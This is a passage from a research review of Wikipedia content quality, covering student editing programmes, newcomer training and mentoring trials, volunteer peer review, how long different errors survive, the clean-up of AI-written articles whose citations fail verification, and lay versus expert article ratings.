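A lack of process expertise could explain the psychologists' low figure. Farzan and Kraut describe several clashes over sources. Wikipedia prefers secondary sources such as textbooks and review articles, while psychologists regard journal articles as the most reliable evidence on recent findings. In one case, students cited several experiments for a single claim, and an editor accused them of drawing their own conclusions from original research. The students satisfied the editor by cutting the citations to one, which left readers with less evidence.

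The evidence that the students had learned the rules is weaker. Farzan and Kraut asked them six factual questions about Wikipedia's policies and formatting code, and the average score was 42%. Some questions covered obscure matters, such as the rules for a feature on the main page, and people can cite sources correctly without being able to recite a policy. Still, students who couldn't answer most of the questions wrote text that survived well. Their instructors may have caught the worst mistakes, or the tasks may have been simple enough that students needed to know only a few rules.

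Students who reported more feedback from instructors and classmates had 71% of their words survive, compared with 63% for those who reported less. Only 127 students, about one in five, answered the survey, so chance could easily produce a difference of this size, though the gain would be useful if it were real.

### Which articles students improve

The average gain hides a large difference between weak and strong articles. Warncke-Wang, Ayukaev and colleagues (2015), in *The Success and Failure of Quality Improvement Projects in Peer Production Communities*, used their own statistical model to predict the grades of 2,914 student-edited articles before and after the students worked on them. For articles that already existed, the results were:

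| Predicted grade before | Rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | 79% | 21% | – |
| Start | 73% | 26% | 1% |
| C | 44% | 54% | 1% |
| B | 16% | 66% | 18% |
| Good Article | 16% | 62% | 22% |

Students usually improved a Stub or a Start, but when they worked on a B-class article, its grade was slightly more likely to fall than to rise. Part of this pattern is automatic, because Stub is the lowest grade. The model was also noisy, predicting a test article's exact grade 59% of the time and coming within one grade about 90% of the time. Still, the pattern is plausible, since anyone who can look up sources can add useful material to a two-paragraph article, while improving a good one requires knowing what it lacks. Wiki Education's advice to choose Stubs and Starts fits this evidence.

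Sixty-six percent of the articles that students created from scratch reached C or B class. Warncke-Wang and colleagues found that new articles tended to end up better than existing ones, perhaps because nobody was already watching them and resisting changes.

Warncke-Wang and colleagues also found that articles with more students working on them ended up with lower grades, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. Each additional student multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 0.9. Both results could be true, because Li and colleagues compared one student with two or more, while Warncke-Wang and colleagues counted every additional student. Adding a second author may improve an article even if adding a fifth makes it worse. Warncke-Wang and colleagues also checked their model against grades that editors had recently assigned to 257 of the student articles, and in that smaller sample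 the effect of group size was not statistically significant. Neither study gives much reason to prefer groups or individuals.

The same paper covers four projects outside universities, and two of them show how little happens when nobody has a particular reason to take part. One promoted a different weak article each day. Of its 249 articles, 56% attracted no contributors on their day, and only 9 went up a grade. The other listed articles needing work, usually for an hour at a time, on Wikipedia's Community Portal, a page with about 10,000 views a day. Of 4,410 listed articles that had been quiet for two weeks, only eight received edits while listed. The comparison with students is uneven because a university term is much longer than an hour or a day, but almost none of the portal's many visitors worked on the listed articles.

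Incentives can change this and determine which improvements people make. In the WikiCup, a contest for Wikipedia editors, a Good Article earned 30 points, a Featured Article earned 100, and raising an article to B earned nothing. Of the submitted articles that began at Start class, 52% ended with a predicted grade of Good Article and only 2% with B. The data come from the pages where contestants claimed their points, so abandoned attempts are probably missing. Even so, contestants seem to have worked towards the grades that earned points.

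### What happens after the course

Student work may become more valuable after the students leave if it attracts other people to the article. Zhu, Walker and Muchnik (2020) tested this in *Content Growth and Attention Contagion in Information Networks*, using the articles that students had expanded in autumn 2016. According to Wiki Education's (2020) summary, they compared about 3,300 of these articles with similarly developed ones that no class had worked on. Ramjohn reports that the students' articles later got 12% more page views. They also got more edits from other people, and some of the extra readers followed links to related articles.

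Ramjohn gives the example of the Wikipedia article on Kalief Browder, who spent three years in a New York jail without trial. In spring 2016 a student expanded the article from about 380 words to more than 5,500. Other editors made 135 changes in the rest of that year, almost exactly as many as the article had received in the previous two years. They gradually replaced some of the student's writing, and the student's share of the text dropped from 82% to 53%.

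This is hard to reconcile with the experiment Hinnosaar and colleagues first reported in *Externalities in Knowledge Production* (2019), in which adding material to a page did little for its later growth. Their result is stronger evidence about cause and effect because they chose at random which pages to add to. Students and instructors choose their topics, and may choose ones that are about to attract more interest anyway. Matching on an article's past cannot fully correct for this. However, expanding an article fourteenfold may have effects that a smaller addition does not. More page views also help only if the new text is right, since a mistake in a popular article misleads more people.

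### Courses that went badly

Giving people an assignment does not guarantee good work. In a 2011 programme in India, students edited the English Wikipedia, and the Wikimedia Foundation later described the early contributions as "poor quality and/or ridden with copyright violations". Copied text takes particular effort to deal with, because it often reads well and someone has to find the original to prove the copying. Warncke-Wang and colleagues left the programme out of their study, partly because of these problems. Their averages therefore describe the American and Canadian courses and would be too optimistic as an estimate for student editing everywhere.

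Ramjohn wrote in 2022 because of a class that had gone wrong the previous December. The Signpost had reported that the course led to harassment on Twitter, and a commenter on Ramjohn's article says the target was a 15-year-old volunteer. Quality scores and text survival do not measure this sort of harm. Ramjohn responds that people judge the programme by its best and worst cases, while staff see nearly everything students do and find that the vast majority goes well. That may be true, but Ramjohn gives no error rate, and the organisation has an interest in it being true.

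### Training and advice for volunteers

The Wikipedia Adventure, a tutorial in the form of a game, taught much of what students learn in their modules, including how to cite sources, write neutrally and talk to other editors. The Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* describes a trial of the game. The researchers randomly chose 1,751 of 1,967 new accounts that had passed a basic check for good faith and invited them to play. Of those invited, 386 completed at least part of the game. Players said in a survey that they liked it and found it useful. But over six months, the researchers found no significant effect of either the invitation or the game itself on how much people edited or how well their text survived.

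The trial could have missed a modest benefit. Only 22% of the people invited played, so if playing improved someone's edits by 10%, the average for everyone invited would rise by about 2%. The comparison group had 216 accounts, probably too few to detect so small a rise. The result does rule out the idea that offering newcomers a good optional tutorial will transform their work. It is also a reason not to judge training by whether people enjoyed it.

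The Teahouse, a friendly forum where newcomers can ask experienced editors questions, did better. In a randomised trial, newcomers who were invited were more likely to keep editing, even though few of them visited. But Bayer, in *"Newcomer Homepage" feature mostly fails to boost new editors*, a research review in The Signpost, notes that other researchers suspect a false positive. The trial tested several outcomes, which raises the chance that at least one would look significant by luck. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, that chance is 40%. This result also concerns whether newcomers kept editing, not how well they edited.

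*Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with about 244,000 new accounts on 27 non-English Wikipedias. The homepage offered easy tasks such as copy-editing, medium ones such as adding references, and hard ones such as expanding short articles, with guidance on how to do each. Newcomers given the homepage were slightly more likely to make a first edit, but no more likely to come back. They made no more constructive edits overall, and other editors rejected the same proportion of their work. The homepage seems to have encouraged people who had not planned to edit and distracted some who had. If it drew in less committed people, their edits could have hidden a small improvement in the others' work, but a large improvement would probably have shown up in a sample this size.

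Personal advice may help a little more. English Wikipedia assigns every new account a volunteer mentor at random, and about a quarter of newcomers' questions never get a reply. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* uses the first questions of about 34,000 newcomers to compare those who got a reply with those who didn't but were similar on 164 characteristics recorded before they asked. Of those who got a reply, 22.2% edited an article in the following two weeks, compared with an estimated 20.3% if they hadn't got one.

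The extra editing was of acceptable quality. The share of newcomers who edited and had at least 80% of their edits kept rose by 1.9 percentage points, while the share who edited and had fewer kept did not change. Mentors seem to have got more people to make acceptable edits, but the study could not establish whether they also made the same people's edits better.

The effect also varied with the type of question. It was 3.4 points for questions about rules and norms and 2.4 points for specific how-to questions, but the study found no effect for people who did not know what to work on. This is plausible, because a mentor can quickly explain how to format a citation but can't easily give someone an interest. Courses solve that problem by requiring students to pick a topic.

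Even the small average effect is uncertain. Mentors were assigned at random, but replies were not, and a newcomer who writes a clear question may be both more likely to get a reply and more likely to keep editing. People who got no reply also had no reply time from which to count the two weeks, so the main analysis used a made-up time that resembled the real ones. When the count started at the same moment for both groups, the effect fell to between 0.8 and 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

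### Training, incentive, selection and supervision

Students probably write more mostly because they are graded. Psychologists knew more than the students but wrote less than a third as much, and visitors to the Community Portal ignored the list of tasks they were shown. Even token rewards have some effect. In a randomised experiment on the German Wikipedia, described in the mentorship study, 42% of newcomers who received a symbolic award were active the next month, compared with 35% of those who didn't. Because the automatic score rises with length and references, much of the 0.25-point gain may simply reflect the hours students put in.

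Selection could explain why a larger percentage of the students' words survived, while hours of work don't. In Halfaker and colleagues' samples, about a fifth of newcomers were vandals or otherwise acting in bad faith, and a student who has to show the result to an instructor is very unlikely to post slurs. Suppose a fifth of Farzan and Kraut's ordinary newcomers were vandals, and other editors deleted everything they wrote. The remaining four-fifths would need a survival rate of 69% to bring the overall average to 55%, and that is slightly better than the students' 67%. The gap could therefore exist even if the training taught the students nothing, although the real share of vandals among people editing psychology articles may have been lower.

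Li and colleagues, two of whom have taught such courses, say that most students enrol without knowing that the course involves Wikipedia, so the programme does not mainly attract people who are keen to edit. But the participants are university students with access to a library, and Li and colleagues lacked the personal data to compare them with similar people outside the programme.

The case for training is weaker than the students' results suggest. Tutorials and guided tasks did little or nothing for volunteers, and the students did badly on a quiz about the rules. But training was optional for most people in the volunteer trials, whereas students have to complete their modules and apply them to a real article within weeks. Compulsory training with immediate practice could therefore work even though an optional game did not.

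The effect of supervision is the hardest to assess because it is mixed with the effects of everything else. The Indian students also had coursework to complete, so an assignment is clearly not enough by itself. Warncke-Wang and colleagues note that the Wikimedia Foundation's human assessments showed larger improvements in the original pilot classes than in the bigger programme that followed. This may be because each class got less supervision as the programme grew, though the later classes also covered different subjects.

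An experiment could separate these causes. Wiki Education could randomly give some classes the full training and others only the assignment and the grade, vary how closely staff check the drafts, and ask specialists to judge the articles without knowing which class wrote them. Until someone does this, the best guess is that grades and selection account for most of the students' advantage, and that training helps mainly when people have to use it and someone checks their work.

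## Peer review on Wikipedia: which errors are caught and which last

Wiki Education pays staff to look over students' work, but most other contributions to Wikipedia depend on volunteers to notice what is wrong with them. Volunteers review in several ways, which differ in when the review happens and who can turn a text down:

| Form of review | When it happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Revert | After an edit goes live | Any editor |
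| Articles for Creation | Before a new article goes live | One experienced volunteer |
| Good Article nomination | When someone nominates the article | One editor who did not write much of it |
| Featured Article candidacy | When someone nominates the article | A coordinator, who judges whether the reviewers agree |
| Peer Review | When someone asks for advice | Nobody, because the advice is optional |

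Reviewers can find all of these faults without knowing the subject. They remove some within minutes and leave others for weeks, depending largely on how much work each kind takes to find.

### What gets an edit reverted

Ideally, editors would revert an edit only because it made the article worse. *A Jury of Your Peers* (Halfaker, Kittur and colleagues, 2009) tested how close Wikipedia comes to this, using a random sample of about 1.4 million edits by registered editors from a January 2008 copy of the English edition. It estimated an edit's quality by counting how many later revisions its words survived.

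They then estimated how a dozen characteristics of an edit and its author were related to the odds of a revert, holding the others constant. Suppose an edit has a 5% chance of a revert. If one characteristic were higher by a standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the model would change that chance to:

- 6.7%, for the share of the editor's last 20 edits that others had reverted for reasons other than vandalism;
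- 6.2%, for the number of active editors whose words the edit removed;
- 5.8%, for how long the removed words had survived;
- 4.2%, for how long the words from the editor's own last 20 edits had survived.

The second result is that edits were more likely to be reverted when they removed the words of "active" editors, meaning people who had edited the article or its discussion page in the previous two weeks. When an edit removed the words of many active editors, the chance of a revert was as high as one in two. Whose words were removed mattered slightly more than the quality of the contributor's recent work, and it mattered just as much when the contributor was experienced and had a good record. It should not matter at all, since Wikipedia discourages people from treating articles as their own. Halfaker and colleagues concluded that a feeling of ownership may lead editors to throw out good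 work.

Another explanation is that active editors are paying attention, while bad edits to quiet articles may go unseen. To the extent this is right, the finding is evidence less of unfair reverts on busy pages than of unnoticed errors surviving on quiet ones.

The measure of quality is also somewhat circular, because it comes from the decisions of the same editors whose fairness is in question. If a stubborn editor restores a poor paragraph every time someone cuts it, its words will count as high quality. Halfaker and colleagues checked the measure against article grades. When the words of the people editing an article over six months lasted one standard deviation longer, the article's grade rose by an extra tenth of a grade. This gives the measure some support, though the grades also come from other editors.

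The same data offer some evidence on whether editors learn. In the full sample, the revert rate fell steadily with time since an editor's first edit, but it hardly changed among editors who lasted at least a year. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from frequently reverted people leaving. Editors may still have learned, since someone who moves from fixing typos to rewriting introductions may get better at editing without being reverted less often.

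### What a revert does to the editor

Reverts also affect the people whose edits are undone. English Wikipedia's editors made nearly 900,000 reverts in 2009, excluding reverts of vandalism and of their own edits. Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011), in *Don't Bite the Newbies*, studied the effects on editors using a sample of 400,000 edits, each by a different registered editor. Other people had reverted half of these edits. For each editor, the researchers compared the week before the edit with the four weeks after it.

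In the first week, activity rose by about 0.3 standard deviations among editors whose work had stood and fell by about 0.1 among reverted editors. After adjustment for experience and type of edit, reverted editors had about half the odds of still editing eight weeks later, compared with unreverted editors. Editors with less than a month's experience were affected most and had not caught up with similar unreverted newcomers after four weeks, whereas those with more than a year's experience caught up within two. Reverts by veterans also discouraged editors more than reverts by newcomers, although veterans may just be better at identifying people who were never going to contribute much.

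Among the reverted editors who stayed, the revert rate later fell by about 4 percentage points, from an underlying rate of about 11%. This was partly because they were more cautious, making smaller changes than the comparison group and removing less of the established text. But Halfaker and colleagues also multiplied the words each editor added per day by the number of revisions those words survived. Reverted editors gained more on this measure than the comparison group, even when the average included those who had left. The researchers concluded that reverts do more good than harm.

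That conclusion is less secure than the finding that reverts precede departures. Suppose an editor spends a week arguing over one paragraph, has five edits reverted, and then gives up. The editor's revert rate will be lower the next week even if they have learned nothing. The researchers left the sampled revert out of the "before" figure, but the other four would still count. The comparison group's revert rate rose over the same period, as would happen if some of those editors had been sampled in an unusually good week.

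The calculation also covers only four weeks. If a newcomer who would have edited for five years leaves after a harsh first revert, the calculation misses almost all of the loss. Reverts clearly protect articles and may teach people something, but four weeks of data can't show whether the lessons are worth the lost editors.

### Drafts reviewed before publication

Articles for Creation is meant to be gentler than publishing directly on the live site, where an experienced editor may tag a newcomer's weak article for deletion within minutes and it may be gone in half an hour. The newcomer instead writes a draft out of public view and submits it for review. The reviewer, who in 2014 needed at least 500 edits and 90 days' experience, checks first for serious violations such as copied text, then whether the topic merits an article, and then whether the draft is neutral and encyclopedic. Reviewers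 decline most drafts, usually with a reason, and the author can revise and resubmit.

Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker (2014) argue in *Accept, decline, postpone* that this drafting process reduced what newcomers produced. They counted how many articles per new page creator stayed on Wikipedia for at least 30 days after publication, and found a clear drop in early 2011, around the time newcomers began to use the process heavily.

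The drop came in February 2011, but the sharp rise in drafting began in the middle of that year, so something else may have started the decline. Some of the missing articles may also have been poor ones that would have survived 30 days because nobody looked at them closely. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these possibilities.

Schneider and colleagues are more persuasive on how the process could lose good articles. Reviewers dealt with 65.5% of submissions within a day, so slow reviewing was not the main problem. But newcomers never submitted 29.4% of their drafts, apparently because many did not understand that they had to. Search engines did not index drafts and other articles did not link to them, so drafts also attracted fewer helpers than articles published directly. A reviewer who found a fixable fault typically sent the draft back to the author, who was often the person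 least able to fix it.

Reviewers also had an incentive to decline drafts, because accepting a bad article drew complaints from other editors, sometimes harsh ones, while wrongly declining a draft mostly upset one newcomer. On a single day, one reviewer might handle drafts about a First World War soldier, a children's television special, a South African band and an Indian village. Schneider and colleagues describe the reviewers as experts on Wikipedia's policy, not on the subjects of the drafts.

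One author complained that a reviewer had declined a medical article for inadequate references, although all of them were correctly cited medical journals. The author asked for help on the medical editors' discussion page, and another reviewer accepted the article within an hour with the same references. An article on an Emmy-winning television programme from the 1980s was accepted only after 15 months and two rejections, at least partly because the draft didn't explain why the programme was important. Schneider and colleagues don't estimate how often such mistakes happened. But the medical case shows that reviewers without subject expertise can raise false alarms as well as miss errors, and why it helps if they can pass a draft to someone who knows the field.

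### Promotion, advice and the shortage of reviewers

A Featured Article gets far more scrutiny than a draft. In 2009, editors nominated 991 candidates and 522 succeeded, according to Dr pda's count in *Content reviewers crucial to setting standards*. Successful candidates had an average of 12 reviewers, compared with 9 for unsuccessful ones. Any editor could support a candidate or oppose it by pointing to specific faults.

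Even when an article has twelve reviewers, they don't all check everything. One volunteer, Ealdgyth, reviewed the reliability of the sources in 78% of the 2009 candidacies, or more than 770 articles. Ealdgyth may have been excellent at this, but if they had misjudged a certain kind of source, the other eleven reviewers would not necessarily have corrected the mistake, and it could have recurred in hundreds of articles.

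There were also fewer reviewers. The number of editors who reviewed at least one Featured Article candidate fell from 1,900 in 2008 to 1,210 in 2009, while the number who nominated articles without reviewing anyone else's rose from 87 to 224. In the comments under Dr pda's article, one former reviewer said that standards for prose had risen so far that it was hard to support an article even after finding nothing wrong with it. Others complained that reviewers picked at grammar and style and overlooked the content. A defender of the process replied that high standards always involve nit-picking. Only a few people made these comments, but it would be natural for reviewers to concentrate on style, since they can judge a clumsy sentence without reading the sources.

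Editors who have worked together before seem to get articles promoted faster. In a study that The Signpost summarised in 2011, Nemoto, Gloor and Laubacher defined two editors as collaborators if they had edited the same article and exchanged messages on their talk pages. Existing collaborations were associated with a 150% higher rate of promotion from B-class to Good Article and a 130% higher rate from Good to Featured. If the rate stayed constant, an article that would otherwise take an average of ten months to become a Good Article would take four.

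Editors who have worked together may be faster because they divide up the work better and know what reviewers will ask for. But experienced editors who are determined to get an article promoted may also recruit people they know, and their determination could explain both the network and the speed. Reviewers may also be more lenient with friends. The study measured how fast articles moved up the scale, not how many mistakes remained, so it is weak evidence that familiar teams catch more errors.

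The Peer Review page is purely advisory. An editor can post an article at any stage of development, and anyone can suggest improvements. Editors requested reviews of 1,478 articles in 2009, and three volunteers wrote 43% of the 2,062 reviews. LT910001's *Peer review*, a 2017 history of the page in The Signpost, reported more requests than ever and still too few people to answer them.

A veteran of the page commented under that history that reviewers are supposed to assess an article's writing, its adherence to Wikipedia's style manual, and its coverage of the subject. Experienced reviewers found the first two fairly easy to assess, but often found coverage the hardest. Reviewers used to list the subjects they felt able to judge, but the lists did not match the articles submitted, many of which were about pop music and video games and few about subjects like covered bridges. Another editor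 had brought in medical and museum specialists, with some good results, but found this very hard to keep up. The specialists were busy, unwilling to comment outside narrow areas, and inclined to dismiss an article quickly if it was not already in decent shape.

The counts and the history show how much people use the page, but not whether it improves articles. Simply comparing reviewed and unreviewed articles would be misleading, because people often ask for advice when they are about to nominate an article for promotion and would have improved it anyway. Because reviewers are scarce, some requests go unanswered, and comparing these with similar requests that received an answer would be fairer. The study of newcomers' questions to mentors took the same approach.

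### How long different errors last

Editors usually repair vandalism quickly. According to a study by Priedhorsky and others, cited in Halfaker and colleagues' 2009 paper, they repaired 42% of it within one page view and 70% within ten.

If every view had the same 42% chance of leading to a repair, 99.6% of vandalism would be gone after ten views, but 30% was still there. Editors probably remove the blatant cases at once, and what remains is either harder to recognise or on pages that few editors visit. An error that has already survived several readers is therefore more likely than a new one to survive the next.

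In 2011, West and Lee directly compared types of harmful content. They studied a year of cases in which administrators had removed text from an article and hidden it from the revision history because it was insulting, disruptive or illegal to publish. According to the Signpost's summary, administrators hid 49,161 revisions in 18,907 incidents. Offensive remarks about particular people made up 58% of the incidents, disruption 29% and copyright violations 11%.

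The content stayed visible for a median of 2 minutes across all incidents, but 21 days for copyright violations. Most incidents involved a single revision, but the average copyright incident covered 12.5, meaning that people had saved the article about a dozen times with the copied text still in it. The median for copied text in general is probably longer than 21 days, since the data include only the cases that somebody eventually found.

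An editor can recognise a slur by reading it, but can prove copying, as in the Indian students' articles, only by finding the original. Each later edit gives someone another chance to look for it, but most people who open an article to fix a date will not investigate a well-written paragraph further down. Editors have since automated part of the search with software that compares new text with published sources, so copied text may not last as long now as it did in 2011.

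Other mistakes are easy to test once someone thinks of testing them. A person without subject expertise can check a claim if there is a source, a count or a program to test it against without too much effort or expense. If the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932" cites a newspaper report that is free online, anyone can open the report and look for the date. If it cites an out-of-print book that only one library holds, the date can still be checked, but few people will go to the trouble. Whether a claim is checkable therefore depends on the claim, its source and what the checker can get hold of.

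A non-expert can check only part of a claim like "The bridge changed how engineers thought about wind." They can confirm that the cited book says so, but judging whether the book is right, or whether most engineers would consider the statement exaggerated, takes someone who knows the field. Under Wikipedia's rules, editors mostly check that a source supports the claim and rely on the source for its accuracy, so a claim can pass this check and still be wrong or exaggerated.

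A checkable claim can also go unchecked for years. Suppose an article has 60 cited sentences, and finding and reading the relevant passage for each takes four minutes. A full check would take four hours, and a Good Article needs only one reviewer. Most reviewers will check a few citations and judge the rest by how careful the writing seems, which is sensible as long as people who are careless with sources also tend to write badly.

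### AI-written text

Because of language models, careful-looking prose is no longer reliable evidence of careful work. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, made this point at a September 2026 discussion reported in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Editors have traditionally decided how far to trust a contributor partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject, but a model can now produce such writing for someone who has read nothing.

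The best data on the resulting errors come from the student programme. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes how staff used the AI detector Pangram to check 3,078 new articles created through the organisation's programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 (about 6%), none from before the release of ChatGPT. About half of the organisation's staff then spent a month in summer 2025 checking the flagged articles against their sources.

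Invented references were expected, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds failed verification, a less visible problem in which a plausible sentence cites a real and relevant source that does not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

These articles could pass all of the easier checks. The prose was fluent, the sources existed, and their titles matched the topic. The articles would also get full credit for their references in the automatic quality score. Wiki Education says that most of the edits it removed had seemed acceptable on a quick reading, and that the problems appeared only when staff opened the sources. Staff proposed deleting some articles they considered beyond repair, but other editors objected to several of the proposals.

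The two-thirds figure needs some caution because Wiki Education did not report how often articles that the detector had passed failed the same test. Students misread sources and attach the wrong footnote without AI, so some of the failures might have happened anyway. Still, few students working from their own notes are likely to get nearly every citation in an article wrong. The articles also date from 2025 and earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. But Ross said in September 2026 that although current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, connecting a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". An art history instructor on the same panel had found some failure of verification in every piece of flagged student text he examined.

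From autumn 2025, Wiki Education ran the detector on students' edits in near real time and emailed anyone whose text was flagged. It also added a training module whose main message was never to paste a chatbot's text into Wikipedia. Of the 6,357 new editors it supported that term, 5% triggered an alert on a live article. Staff had expected about 25%, based on the earlier trend.

The comparison with the trend is suggestive, but every class received the emails, so nobody knows what the rate would have been without them. Some students may also have learned to disguise AI text instead of giving it up. The detector's record on old student work shows that it rarely mistakes human prose for AI, though it had trouble with bibliographies and outlines. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an update about six months later, reported that the flagged share of students' content had fallen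 to just above 10% from its peak in spring 2025. It also acknowledged that the organisation had no good way to measure how much AI text the detector missed.

The most useful part of the procedure may come after text is flagged, when staff take it off the live article and ask the student to confirm each claim by quoting the paragraph of the source that supports it. If the student can do this, the text can return, whether a person or an AI wrote it. This makes the student, rather than the reviewer, do the laborious work of finding the passage. The reviewer then has to compare one sentence with one paragraph, which takes a minute and rarely requires a degree in the subject.

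Wiki Education is now building the same step into the course. In a new exercise, students try to verify an article containing text that the detector flagged in an earlier class. The organisation is also redesigning its peer review so that students check whether classmates' sources support their claims. It has not yet published results on whether the redesigned review finds more errors than the old one.

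### Rules and clean-up

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia adopted a policy that broadly prohibits editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content (quoted in 404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The earlier guideline had covered only new articles generated from scratch (Adair 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and nearly all supported the change.

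There are two exceptions. Editors can use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They can also use one to help translate an article into English if they know the original language well enough to check the result. In both cases the editor can notice the model's mistakes, because they either wrote the text or can read the original.

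The ban is hard to enforce by looking at the prose. According to Quartz, the guidelines warn reviewers not to act on writing style alone, since some people naturally write like a language model. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) reports that administrators can quickly delete a page with clear signs of unreviewed machine writing, but that a high detector score is not sufficient evidence. Detectors help editors decide where to look, but the evidence for removing text has to come from elsewhere, most often its sources.

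WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group founded in 2023, does much of this work. Its guide advises volunteers to start with suspicious phrases or formatting, check whether the citations support the text, and then look at the same editor's other recent additions. If one paragraph is unreliable, the rest of that editor's work is a better place to search than a random article. The guide also recommends talking to the editor before assuming the worst.

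One of the group's examples is an article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*. An AI-written passage cited real German and French sources that had little to do with the text, and the French one was about a different creature. A reviewer who checked only that the sources existed would have passed it. Anyone who could read French could have seen the problem in a few minutes without training in entomology, but an article on an obscure beetle is unlikely to attract many such reviewers. One volunteer has built an AI tool that compares citations with claims, which could make such checks much easier, though the group's co-founder Ellia Lebleu says that it makes mistakes too.

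Someone can generate an article in a minute, but checking its sources may take hours, which makes the shortage of reviewers worse. Wiki Education estimates that its staff spent far more time cleaning up the flagged articles than the students had probably spent creating them. During the debate over the deletion rule, one reviewer of new articles said he was "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", according to *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*. When reviewers fall behind, they are likely to spend less time on each text, and opening the sources is the obvious step to skip.

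Opening the cited source is no longer always enough to check a claim. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that consist largely of AI-generated articles. LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 references on Wikipedia lead to 2,187 of them. A volunteer who follows one of these links may find that the page supports the claim word for word, though possibly nobody ever checked whether it was true. An editor who knows Wikipedia's rules on reliable sources might become suspicious of the site, but catching such sites one link at a time is difficult. Comparing every reference with Next's list is much easier, because a program can do it for the whole encyclopedia.

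## Non-experts as raters of Wikipedia articles, singly and pooled

A reviewer can improve an article by finding one unsupported sentence, but a rater has to judge the whole text. Lay people have rated Wikipedia articles in a small paid experiment, a public feedback scheme and interviews, and in each case researchers could compare their ratings with those of experienced editors. The two groups partly agree, but a single lay rating is a poor guide to an article's quality. Averaging many ratings helps, but much less if the raters all make the same mistakes.

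### Paid raters and administrators

*Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (Kittur, Chi and Suh, 2008) tested whether anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, could rate Wikipedia articles in place of experts. In an earlier study, Wikipedia administrators (experienced editors whom the community trusts with extra powers) had rated 14 articles, including "Germany", "Hinduism", "Noam Chomsky" and "KaDee Strickland", about an American actress. Kittur and colleagues showed the workers the same July 2006 versions that the administrators had rated.

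In the first experiment, workers earned 5 cents for each article they rated. They scored its writing, accuracy, neutrality, structure and overall quality from 1 to 7. They also had to suggest improvements, mainly so that the researchers could tell who had read the article. Within two days, 58 workers had supplied 210 ratings.

Many of the workers had clearly not read much of the articles. Almost half of their suggestions were useless, such as "None" or a request for more pictures that one worker pasted in for every article. Workers completed 64 of the ratings in less than a minute. The researchers considered a response suspect if it had either problem, and 123 of the 210 (59%) did. The workers' average scores correlated with the administrators' at 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

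The payment rewarded speed, and some workers took advantage of it. Eight workers submitted 73% of the suspect responses, so the low correlation is poor evidence that lay people can't judge articles.

For the second experiment, the researchers redesigned the task so that faking an answer would take about as much effort as giving an honest one. Before rating an article, workers had to count its references, images and sections, and give four to six keywords that summarised it. The researchers could check all of these answers.

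| | First version | With four checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 58 | 124 |
| Ratings | 210 | 277 |
| Meaningless or copied text | 49% | 2.5% |
| Ratings done in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The new questions clearly made workers spend more time on the task. The time nearly tripled, and that comparison doesn't depend on what the workers wrote. The fall in meaningless text is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the first version asked for criticism and the second asked for keywords, which are easier to provide.

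It is much less certain that the ratings improved. With only 14 articles, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.81 for the first correlation and from 0.20 to 0.88 for the second. These intervals overlap so much that chance could easily explain the difference. Kittur and colleagues also replaced the separate scores with a single overall one, so the checkable questions were not the only change.

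If the rise was real, the workers may have read more carefully and judged better, or counting may have drawn their attention to the features that administrators look for. Someone who has just counted 90 references will probably give the article a high score, and so will an administrator who cares about sourcing. Kittur and colleagues suggest that the questions helped partly because they resembled checks that experts make. If the second explanation is right, the workers came to agree with the administrators without getting any better at noticing a false claim.

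The administrators were experts in Wikipedia's process, but the experiment did not ensure that they knew about Hinduism or German history. The correlation of 0.66 therefore suggests that a crowd of lay people can roughly reproduce the judgments of people who know Wikipedia's rules. The experiment did not measure how many factual errors either group missed.

The design lesson is better supported. A few quick questions with known answers deter careless raters and make any who remain easy to identify, and this should work for almost any rating task.

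A current project, *WikiAnnotate* (Ross, 2026), pays for process expertise instead. It invites editors with at least 1,000 edits to assess articles in detail, at $21 for a batch of five. That is $4.20 an article, 84 times what the Mechanical Turk workers got. The ratings will help train a replacement for the automatic quality score, which can't distinguish an experienced editor's good article from an AI-written imitation. A batch should take 30 to 60 minutes, or 6 to 12 minutes per article, which is enough time to assess the structure and open a couple of sources but not to verify an article with 60 citations.

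### Ratings from millions of readers

Wikipedia has also asked readers to rate its articles. In September 2010, The Signpost (2010) reported, it began testing the Article Feedback Tool on articles about US public policy. The tool was a form at the foot of the page. According to *Wikipedia feedback ratings as an epistemic tool* (2013), readers gave one to five stars for how trustworthy, objective, complete and well written the article was, and could tick a box to declare themselves "highly knowledgeable about this topic". Wikipedia did not check this claim. The Wikipedian's *This Wikipedia Article Is Not Yet Rated* explains that ratings expired after 30 further edits because a score for an old version may not fit the new one.

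The early results encouraged the Wikimedia Foundation. Its deputy director, Erik Möller, wrote in 2011 that readers' ratings could be a valuable way to predict which articles were good or bad, and announced that the tool would expand from 3,000 articles to 100,000. It later spread much further. *Measuring Quality Content* (Hyland, 2012) analysed six months of data, with 2,487,522 responses on 795,353 articles. Each response could contain four scores. Most raters were not editors.

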